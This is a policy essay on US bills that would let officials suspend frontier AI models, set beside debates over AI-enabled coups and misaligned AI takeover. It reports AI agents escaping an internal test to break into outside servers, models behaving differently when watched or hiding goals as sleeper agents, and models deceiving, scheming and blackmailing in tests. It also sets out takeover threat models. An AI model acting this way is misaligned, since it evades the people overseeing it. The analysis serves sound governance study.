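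AI regulators have much less to work with. The industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak in June, and the government published no conditions for ending its order. A clean test may also prove less about an AI model than about an aircraft, because a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when engineers are watching. Perez warns that an AI agent may work around an attempt to stop it and even corrupt the evidence officials rely on. If the law kept a model offline until its developer proved it safe, officials acting on a pretext could reject one repair after another, and honest officials might never feel sure enough to accept one. A time limit therefore matters more for AI than for aircraft.

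Other parts of the aviation model would be easy to copy. An order could state from the start what the developer must fix, who will check the repair and how customers can safely stop using the model, which matters if a hospital depends on it. A repair can also reach users faster than it reaches an aircraft, because a developer can update a model on its own servers. When the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company similarly sent out a software update, and the cars stayed on the road.

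The length of the first order should depend on how quickly the evidence can improve. Testers can reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on rival models within days, so an order based on a jailbreak could reasonably lapse after a week or two if the government had not done so. Misalignment may take months to diagnose, and a short order could end before officials had either proof of danger or much reassurance. A sensible law might then let the full suspension expire but keep narrower limits, such as restricting access to vetted users, while the government prepares its case.

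## How the emergency orders proposed in Congress would work

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last at most 45 days, whatever the danger, including a jailbreak or misalignment. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, reached the House the same day. It lets a developer go to court immediately, which the FRONTIER Act does not, but it sets no end date for orders.

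### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. The Secretary can limit an order to certain users or purposes, or make it apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. The section does not authorize seizure.

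A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
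- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself may not have to be close. If a model on sale today could foreseeably help someone build a weapon next year, the risk is arguably present today. This reading lets officials act before any incident, for example when a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but it also makes a pretextual order much easier to justify. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, assuming that Congress meant the word to exclude some risks.

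Under the bill, officials in June would have had to connect the Fable 5 jailbreak to a cyber weapon and to damage on this scale. Anthropic's main defense, that other public models could find the same flaws, would have been weaker. The bill excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a rival's chatbot would not count. Anthropic could still argue that help several companies sell to anyone is "publicly available", because that part of the definition has no such restriction.

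Section 8 ignores rival models, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to others that are just as dangerous. But it lacks the equal-treatment rule in Anthropic's framework, so the Secretary could suspend a critic's model and leave equally dangerous ones on sale.

### From a provisional order to a final one

A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the Secretary can issue it without a technical assessment. The Secretary must first notify the developer and let it respond and fix the fault, unless the danger is too imminent for that. In that case, the Secretary must serve a written explanation of the urgency with the order and promptly afterwards offer the developer the chance to fix the fault.

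The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must state its preliminary basis, what it restricts, the conditions for ending it, and any repair that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise. This stops a developer from making a small change and releasing the same model under a new name. But developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so an order against one model could delay much of a company's research.

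The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the official who issued the order judges whether it was justified. The developer's right to see all the information behind the order is probably the more useful part of the hearing. The bill makes no exception for classified material, though officials would very likely resist handing it over.

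To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a full written finding that states its factual basis. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This gives officials a reason not to publish any methods, because the assessment isn't required without them.

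A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the current facts. The burden rises between the provisional and the final order but does not rise again at renewal, whereas under Ackerman's plan each extension needs more votes than the last. Nobody outside the Commerce Department has to approve a renewal. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement.

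According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the largest developers would have to retain an independent, licensed verification organization. If that organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could ignore the referral, or issue an order without one.

### One order, day by day

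If the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 12 and the developer requests a hearing on the last possible day, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | The order takes effect |
| 3 | June 15 | Deadline for sending four congressional committees the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | June 22 | Deadline for requesting a hearing |
| 40 | July 22 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
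| 45 | July 27 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | October 25 | A final order issued at the last moment lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting the hearing sooner, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that comes before day 45. For example, a request on June 12 would require a decision by July 12, and the order would end by July 19 unless a final order replaced it.

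Delay by the Secretary also helps the developer. If the developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide the case before issuing a final order, and the provisional order lapses on day 45 even if the case is undecided. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A rule like this would have hindered the Interior Department's second drilling moratorium in 2010.

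Congress would receive notice of the order but would not vote on it. The committees could hold hearings or embarrass the Secretary, but members who wanted to end the order would have to pass a law.

### An 18-day shutdown under the bill

Section 8 bars every court from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. After that, the federal district court in Washington can review both orders, and must set a schedule within 10 days after a lawsuit is filed. It can overturn a final order only if the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge generally upholds an order if the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, even if the judge would have decided differently. The final order stays in force during the lawsuit unless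 the court pauses it.

If a provisional order ends without a final order, ordinary court review never becomes available. The June controls lasted 18 days, but under Section 8, even a developer that requested a hearing within an hour could not have counted on a decision before day 30. If the Secretary lifted the order on day 18 or let it lapse later, no court could decide whether the evidence had supported it. Customers such as Legion LegalTech would face the same bar and would also have no right to a hearing.

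Forcing a court case by disobeying the order would be dangerous. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting 18 days could cost up to $180 million. Anyone who willfully violates an order also risks up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and written decisions to lift an order, but does not have to publish provisional orders. If a provisional order lapsed on day 45, the committees would have a copy and the developer could discuss it publicly, but the government might not explain it to the public.

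A developer in Anthropic's position would still have been better off in some ways, because it would have received a written basis for the order and conditions for ending it, and could have demanded the evidence. Losing access to the courts would have made little difference in June, because no court ruled before the controls ended. It would matter more where evidence of bad faith is plain from the start. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued.

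The bill's most serious weakness as a protection against abuse is probably that an official who wanted to hurt a critic for six weeks could issue a provisional order, let it lapse, and never have to defend the evidence in court. Congress could fix this without slowing the first order by letting a court review a provisional order after the first week or two.

### Does the constitutional exception cover retaliation?

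The exception preserves claims "that this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act" violates the Constitution. A developer alleging retaliation usually argues instead that the Secretary used the power in its case to punish its speech. It can argue this while accepting that Congress may create the power. Judge Lin upheld a claim of this kind in the Pentagon case.

Read literally, the exception does not cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation. The wording also resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which let companies challenge an agency's basic structure in district court before the agency finished its case against them. If the drafters had that decision in mind, they probably meant the exception to be narrow.

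The developer's best reply would rely on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could bring constitutional claims even though the statute gave the agency's director very wide discretion over dismissals. The Court said that Congress must be clear if it intends to bar such claims. The government would answer that Section 8 is clear and only postpones the claim until there is a final order. That answer is much weaker if no final order ever comes, but on day 5 neither the developer nor the judge can know whether one will.

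The developer could challenge Section 8 itself by arguing that a suspension of up to 45 days without access to a court violates due process. The exception clearly preserves that claim. But proof of the Secretary's malice would be largely irrelevant to it, and the developer would have to persuade a judge to rule against an emergency statute during an apparent emergency.

Congress could settle the question by adding "or an order issued under it" to the exception. Developers would then allege retaliation more often, and judges would have to dismiss weak claims quickly. But retaliation is hard to prove, so the change should put few good-faith orders at risk.

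### Can officials avoid the bill by naming another ground?

Ackerman's debate with Cole showed that a new emergency law restrains officials very little if they can keep using older ones. The FRONTIER Act deals with this through an exclusivity clause, which would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model "in whole or in substantial part" because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any action taken on that ground outside Section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

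The clause depends on the reason for the action, so the Commerce Department might avoid it by giving a different reason. It could resend the June letter, which relied on rules about emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, and say that it was worried about foreign access. The developer could at least sue immediately, because the bar on early court review covers only provisional orders. It could also cite statements like David Sacks's post about a "cyber weapon" as evidence that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

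That argument works best against officials who sincerely feared a catastrophe but used the wrong statute. If the letter was retaliation, officials cited foreign access but meant to punish the developer, and neither reason concerns catastrophic risk. The developer would have to argue that officials did fear a catastrophe, which undercuts its claim that they acted on a pretext. Its lawyers can argue both in the alternative, but evidence for one would tend to weaken the other.

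The damage threshold creates another way around the exclusivity clause. If officials expected a hacking campaign to cost $400 million and injure nobody, the danger would fall outside both Section 8 and the clause. Officials could then use export law, with fewer safeguards than they would face for a greater danger.

A stronger clause would cover any federal action on safety or security grounds that has the effect of taking a frontier model away from the general public. It would have covered the June letter, even though that letter focused on foreigners. But it could also cover ordinary sanctions and export controls, which limit whom a developer may serve, so Congress would need to exempt measures that the developer can carry out without cutting off its other customers.

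The existing wording may also cover informal pressure, since it applies to any "action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But the main consequence is that the action becomes unenforceable, and a request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 was never enforceable anyway.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Several other kinds require no harm, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

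The trigger is therefore broad for loss of control, since many ordinary malfunctions could count as pursuing an unintended goal. It is much narrower for misuse by people, because officials would generally have to wait for deaths or damage. The June jailbreak probably would not have qualified, since researchers produced it in testing and nobody reported harm.

It is unclear whether the July intrusion at Hugging Face would qualify. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached other people's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed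 the intrusion, so it may not have been written with such a case in mind.

The Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from cutting off one account to shutting the system down. The developer would have two days to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused, so it could be rejected without any reason being given. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order would eventually end if the Secretary did not respond.

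The developer could petition the D.C. Circuit at any time until August 11, apparently without seeking reconsideration first, so it could go to court on the first day. This is the Kill Switch Act's main advantage for a developer facing retaliation. But the bill does not require expedited review or set a burden of proof. The order also has no end date, and the bill doesn't specify when the Secretary must lift it. In the Pentagon case, the same court took 200 days to rule, and an order based on weak evidence could easily last that long.

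The bill would also let the administration change which companies it covers. At first, it would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. But the Secretary must update both definitions every year by regulation, and could redraw them to include a critic or leave out an ally. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

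Some of the Kill Switch Act's duties would be worth adding to the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, end users' access, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. After an order, they would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that they had complied. Officials would then verify their compliance. The preserved records would help investigators understand a real emergency and help a court decide later whether an order was justified.

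Congress could pass both bills, but it would have to edit one of them. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would bar enforcement of a Homeland Security order based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to Section 8.

### Rasser's 72-hour review

Neither bill requires anyone outside the issuing department to test the government's evidence. Rasser would give that job to a new agency with its own statute that builds on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For a credible and acute threat, the agency could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Independent validation and a written determination would have to follow within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

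Developers often test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that three days could be enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from a 30-day review before the model's release. The center has completed more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that such baselines are feasible. For a jailbreak like the one in June, testers could try the reported technique on Fable 5 and its rivals within the 72 hours. The argument is weaker for an agent that escapes from an unreleased model, because the agency may have no baseline for that model.

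Rasser also matches the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a patch and closer monitoring, while a moderate risk of misuse might lead to narrower access. If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, the agency could impose temporary restrictions. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. The FRONTIER Act permits equally narrow orders but does not require the Secretary to try one first.

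The plan depends on money and independence that the center lacks. Rasser says the center has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year. Fixed terms would protect the new agency's leaders only if the president could not dismiss them at will, and in recent years the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to restrict such dismissals.

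If the 72-hour review must come before the temporary order, an escaped agent has three days to spread. Congress could avoid this delay by letting the Secretary issue a provisional order immediately and requiring the agency to report within 72 hours. An order that failed the review could then end after about three days, which neither bill guarantees.

### Stopping powers in other countries

Other countries offer few complete examples for Congress to copy. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with binding rules about stopping AI systems: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labeling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU's act, one of the Korean laws, and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mainly provide for suspending a service or ending a company's right to use a system.

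The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority can order anyone to use it. The European Commission can, however, require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korea's power is the closest to an emergency order. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, since no single agency is responsible for the power. Giving the power to so many officials also means that more of them could misuse it. Vietnam's law lets the authorities require a temporary suspension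 or recall after a serious incident, so, like the Kill Switch Act, it requires that something has already gone wrong.

Perez criticizes the Kill Switch Act for setting no time limit and no conditions for resuming operation. Perez wants every emergency order to state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show a new need for it, and specify who may certify that the system can run again. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act meets most of these requirements, but it leaves the certification to the Secretary who issued the order.

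Perez would also let officials give orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models, or connect agents to outside tools. This matters because an agent's program may run on one company's servers while the model runs on another's, so stopping one can leave the other working. The FRONTIER Act binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with it, which might include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model on the developer's behalf. It probably would not bind someone unconnected to the developer whose servers held an escaped copy. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that operate AI systems and earn large revenues from them. Officials might therefore have nobody they could usefully order to act in the loss-of-control cases that worry supporters most.

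### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and according to Perez, Representative Moran was its only cosponsor. The FRONTIER Act had not yet had a committee session as of late August.

Both competed with dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in the two chambers by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

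President Trump's opposition was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on September 15 that he still opposed regulation and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. Two weeks later the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

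The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. None of the state laws in Perez's survey lets officials stop a running model, so the states would lose no emergency power. But legislators who value the state laws have a reason to oppose the bill even if they like Section 8.

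Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and could revise the text.

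## What each kind of mistake would cost

If the sponsors of the two House bills reintroduce them in 2027, they will have to decide how much delay to accept in return for protection against abuse. Nobody has the data to calculate the right amount, but a simple comparison can show which facts the decision depends on.

### Weighing a safeguard against its delay

Suppose officials try to use an emergency power many times over the years. Let q be the chance that an attempt responds to a real danger, so that 1 − q is the chance that it rests on a pretext. Each abusive order does harm A, and a safeguard stops a share s of them. The safeguard also slows the genuine orders, and each delay does extra harm L. (In the earlier formula for suspending a model, L was all the harm that a suspension would prevent. Here it is only the part that happens because the order comes late.) The safeguard is worth having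 if

(1 − q) × s × A > q × L

The left side is the abuse prevented per attempt, and the right side is the harm from delay.

Suppose a court must approve every order in advance. As an illustration with invented numbers, say that 80% of attempts to use the powers are genuine, the court stops half of the abusive ones, an abusive order does 200 units of harm, and delaying a genuine order does 20. Per attempt, the court then prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 20 units of harm from abuse and causes 0.8 × 20 = 16 through delay, for a net gain of 4. A small change in the numbers can reverse this result. If 84% of attempts were genuine, prior review would do slightly more harm than good.

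If the order instead takes effect at once and the court rules afterwards, the harm from delay might fall to 1 rather than 0, since officials still need some time to prepare their papers. But the court can no longer prevent the harm an abusive order does before the ruling, so the result depends on how large that harm is.

| Type of review | Abuse prevented | Harm from delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
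| Prior review | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Later review, with 30% of the abuse done before the ruling | 14 | 0.8 | 13.2 |
| Later review, with 90% of the abuse done before the ruling | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With these numbers, later review is better if less than about 76% of the harm comes before the ruling. That is probably true of most suspensions, because the developer can switch the model back on and its losses build up over weeks. A seizure probably does more of its harm before the ruling than that, because officials can copy the weights on the first day. An abusive seizure would also do more harm in total. If A were 1,000 instead of 200, and 90% of the harm came before the ruling, the gain would be 84 from prior review and 9.2 from later review.

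Some suspensions, like seizures, are hard to reverse. A small developer with one product may lose most of its customers in the first week. Officials may also want a concession more than they want the model switched off, and a developer may agree to one before any court has ruled, as Anthropic did in June. In either case, a later ruling would prevent very little of the harm. Congress could make later review more useful in the second case by voiding any promise a developer makes under an order that a court later overturns.

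### What the test leaves out

The formula treats q as fixed, but a safeguard can discourage officials from trying to abuse the power. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts would be abusive and that prior review deters half of those. Ten abusive attempts remain, and the court stops five of them. The review therefore prevents 15 abusive orders, worth 3,000 units, for 1,600 units of delay. Its net gain is 14 units per original attempt, compared with 4 without deterrence.

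Deterrence also makes a good safeguard look bad, because the ten abusive orders that nobody attempted would not be in the record. Anyone studying it afterwards would find 90 attempts, only ten of them abusive, and five refusals by the court. Those refusals prevented 1,000 units of harm and the delays caused 1,600, so the safeguard would appear to do more harm than good.

The formula also omits mistaken orders. Suppose that ten of the 80 attempts counted as genuine were honest errors, each doing 100 units of harm, and that the court catches half of them. Review then prevents another 500 units of harm. The harm from delay also falls by 200 units, because delaying an order against a safe model hurts nobody. The gain from prior review rises from 4 to 11 units per attempt. Because review can catch honest errors, even a legislator who fully trusts the current administration could want it.

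Judges' mistakes are also left out, and they may matter more than either of these omissions, though they count against prior review. A judge who wrongly refuses a genuine order causes a missed emergency, which is much worse than a delay. If the court refused one in 20 of the 80 genuine orders, and each refusal did 500 units of harm, the total would be 2,000 units, while prior review gained only 400 over the 100 attempts in the original example. This is a reason to set a low burden of proof at the start more than a reason to avoid courts, since a judge who only asks whether officials have some real evidence will seldom refuse a genuine order.

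A and L are also averages over cases of very different severity. Most abusive orders would cost a critic some money, and most delays would change little. The averages depend mainly on two rare outcomes: an order that helps a small group take lasting control of a country, and a delay that lets an AI system escape human control for good. People who write about AI risk disagree sharply about how likely and how bad these outcomes are.

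### The case that concentrated power is the larger danger

*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of the first outcome. It starts from the premise that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, civil servants can leak a plan, and workers can strike. AI systems that do these people's jobs would remove that limit on a ruler's power, and the ruler would no longer have to share power to keep supporters loyal.

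The study identifies three ways in which this could lead to a coup. First, a leader could openly deploy AI systems that obey only that leader, which would be most dangerous in an army of autonomous weapons. Second, someone inside a developer could train models that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to one person, and these models could pass that loyalty on to the models they help to build. Researchers have already made simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning and hacking. The coup-makers might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

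Heads of state and company chiefs would face different obstacles to an AI-enabled coup. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains that a president could openly insist that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief. A chief executive would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them from employees, outside auditors, military contractors and anyone who tested the stored weights with better methods years later. But a chief executive has exclusive access to the company's best models by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it.

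Seizing a developer is that kind of intervention, which is why an abusive seizure could be so harmful. Officials could also threaten a suspension to bargain for the model, though the suspension itself would not give it to them. Davidson worries that nothing prevents the executive from demanding models without guardrails, and that developers would have little power to refuse. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" was a milder demand of this kind.

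Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at around 10%, and calls the figure "very made up". Davidson reasons that a coup needs a couple of steps, each less likely than not. Two steps at 40% each would give 16%, and Davidson wonders whether to add the company route and the presidential route together, which would raise the figure. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson gives the same 10% for the next 30 years, against about 2% if political trends continued without AI. The comparison is more informative than either number because it implies that AI accounts for most of the danger. American democracy's survival of past emergency powers is therefore only partly reassuring.

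Davidson gives takeover by misaligned AI roughly the same 10% as coups, and ranks it first in importance. Coups rank first only after an adjustment for how few people work on preventing them. That adjustment makes sense for a researcher choosing a project, but it is irrelevant to a legislator setting a burden of proof, because an abusive order does the same harm however many people work on the problem.

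### Would a human takeover be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, written in early 2025, Davidson defends the stronger claim that a takeover by a person might be worse than one by an AI system. The argument begins by comparing ordinary people with ordinary models. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers choose what to reward in a model and can watch it much more closely than anyone can watch a person. Davidson thought the models of the time were kinder and more honest than most people.

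But a person or AI system that has seized the world is not typical, so Davidson asks what we could infer from a takeover about the values of whoever carried it out. An AI takeover would be a bad sign about the system's values. We know roughly how much human values vary but far less about what a future AI system might want, so the worst AI systems could be much worse than the worst people. A takeover would also mean that the developer had failed to make the system accept human control. Davidson thinks this failure is only moderate evidence that the system's other values are bad, since a system could care about people and still refuse to obey them.

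Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Someone willing to seize absolute power is more likely than average to be a narcissist or a psychopath. People can also be cruel out of revenge or sadism, whereas an AI system with strange goals would have no reason to be. And a dictator may ignore good advice and accidentally cause a catastrophe that a very capable AI system would avoid. Davidson does concede that a ruler with limitless wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

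Critics focused on the claim that models are nicer than people. One critic, replying to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, accepts the argument if alignment turns out to be easy but rejects it if alignment is hard, because AI systems would then be more likely to take over and would have worse values when they did. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, noting that developers increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward finishing the job, and that a system trained this way might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are hard to reconcile with the claim that models are reliably nicer than people.

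Another critic argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human dictatorship to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. A third participant answered that no one has ever had enough power to test this, since past conquerors needed other people's help, and that a ruler who could replace the population with AI systems might do so. The critic replied, persuasively, that life under a dictator may eventually improve, while extinction rules that out.

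Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on future models keeping fairly good values even when attempts to control them have failed. That may be true, but it is a weak basis for ranking the two dangers. A is worth taking seriously without that assumption, because a dictatorship that AI made permanent would be a disaster even if extinction were worse.

### The case that misalignment is the larger danger

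According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in the book that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI. On this view, a human dictator is a secondary worry because the dictator would soon lose control of the AI too.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, since computers can run faster than brains and developers can enlarge them at will. It also argues that a system able to complete long, difficult tasks must keep pursuing an objective when something gets in its way, as a chess program does. Developers cannot yet choose that objective reliably. They adjust a model until its behavior looks right, which does not show what the model will pursue in new situations. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected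 humans for having descendants but left them wanting other things, such as sweets. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference, so MIRI concludes that a superhuman system with the wrong goal would resist correction, compete with people for control, and win.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively. Few others estimate it that high. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as putting it at 10% over 20 years on one occasion and at more than 50% on another.

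In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei objects that MIRI treats a plausible story about incentives as proof. He writes that models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. They pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. He still considers misalignment a real risk, because models have deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests, and one lasting, destructive pattern in a very capable system would be enough to cause serious harm. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an obvious interest in thinking that these systems can be made safe, but his objection identifies the weakest step in MIRI's argument. MIRI needs to show that training will almost certainly produce the wrong goal, and its comparison with evolution shows only that this can happen.

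The philosopher Will MacAskill, responding in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance of AI takeover at 1% to 10% and thinks sensible estimates run up to 40%. He favors many partial measures over a single worldwide halt. One of MIRI's defenders asked how small measures could ever add up to decades of delay, or to an AI system that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill answers that MIRI would have to show that all current safety work, along with help from future AI systems and any time governments manage to gain, makes no real difference. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly complains that MIRI's book defends three of its premises at length but hardly defends two others it relies on just as heavily.

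The critics of the 90% estimate have the stronger case, but the dispute matters less than it seems to. Even at MacAskill's figure of about 5%, an AI takeover would be among the worst risks any government faces. And L could be small even at 90%, because it measures how much a few days of delay would add to the danger. MIRI mainly fears that companies will finish building superhuman AI over the coming years, and it wants to halt development for decades. Five days in court would make little difference to a halt that long. The same delay could be decisive if agents were copying themselves onto outside servers, but we can't infer from MIRI's overall estimate how often a government would get that kind of warning and be able to act on it.

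### How one takeover could lead to the other

The two dangers are also connected. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noticed an awkward result of ranking them. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then welcome a coup. At a 20% chance, a coup would cut the expected loss from 20% of the future's value to 10%.

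The reply was that a coup would not reliably prevent AI takeover. A person who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons and strategy, and cannot rely on other people to monitor it because most of them oppose the coup. A misaligned AI can then keep the power for itself. If the AI hands the power over, alignment was probably working, so there was less risk of AI takeover to begin with.

If, with the same numbers, a misaligned AI takes over in 20 cases out of 100 whether or not anyone attempts a coup, all the value is lost in those cases. In the other 80, a coup destroys 10% of the value and prevents nothing. The expected loss is therefore 28% with a coup and 20% without one. This version is too pessimistic if a new dictator would slow down AI development, and one participant thought that a coup would at least end the race inside the country. But the argument for welcoming a coup works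 only if the two dangers are largely independent, which they probably aren't.

Davidson describes a similar sequence on the AXRP podcast. A president who wrongly believes that military AI is aligned makes it personally loyal, uses it to stage a coup, and later loses control of the country to the AI. An emergency power that made such a coup easier would also make AI takeover more likely, so part of the harm from AI takeover belongs in A as well as in L.

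### Why the ranking does not settle the design

Someone who thinks AI takeover is far worse than human takeover could still favor strong safeguards on the power, because the test depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how harmful. With q at 0.8 and s at 0.5, prior review is worthwhile whenever A is more than eight times L. A is the chance that an abusive order leads to a human takeover, multiplied by the harm of that takeover. L is the chance that a delay leads to an AI takeover, multiplied by the harm of that takeover.

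Suppose someone thinks AI takeover is ten times as bad as human takeover and is deciding whether a court should approve seizures in advance. An abusive seizure might have a 1% chance of leading to a human takeover, while delaying a genuine one might add a 0.01% chance of AI takeover, because officials can suspend the model while the court considers the case. The expected harm from abuse, A, is then ten times the expected harm from delay, L, so this person should favor prior review. Now suppose someone else thinks human takeover is twice as bad as AI takeover, assigning them 20,000 and 10,000 units of harm, and is deciding about week-long suspensions. If an abusive suspension has a 0.01% chance of leading to a human takeover, A is 2 units. If delaying a genuine suspension adds a 0.1% chance of AI takeover, L is 10 units, so this person should let officials act at once. These probabilities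 are also invented, but they are no more implausible than those in the published debate.

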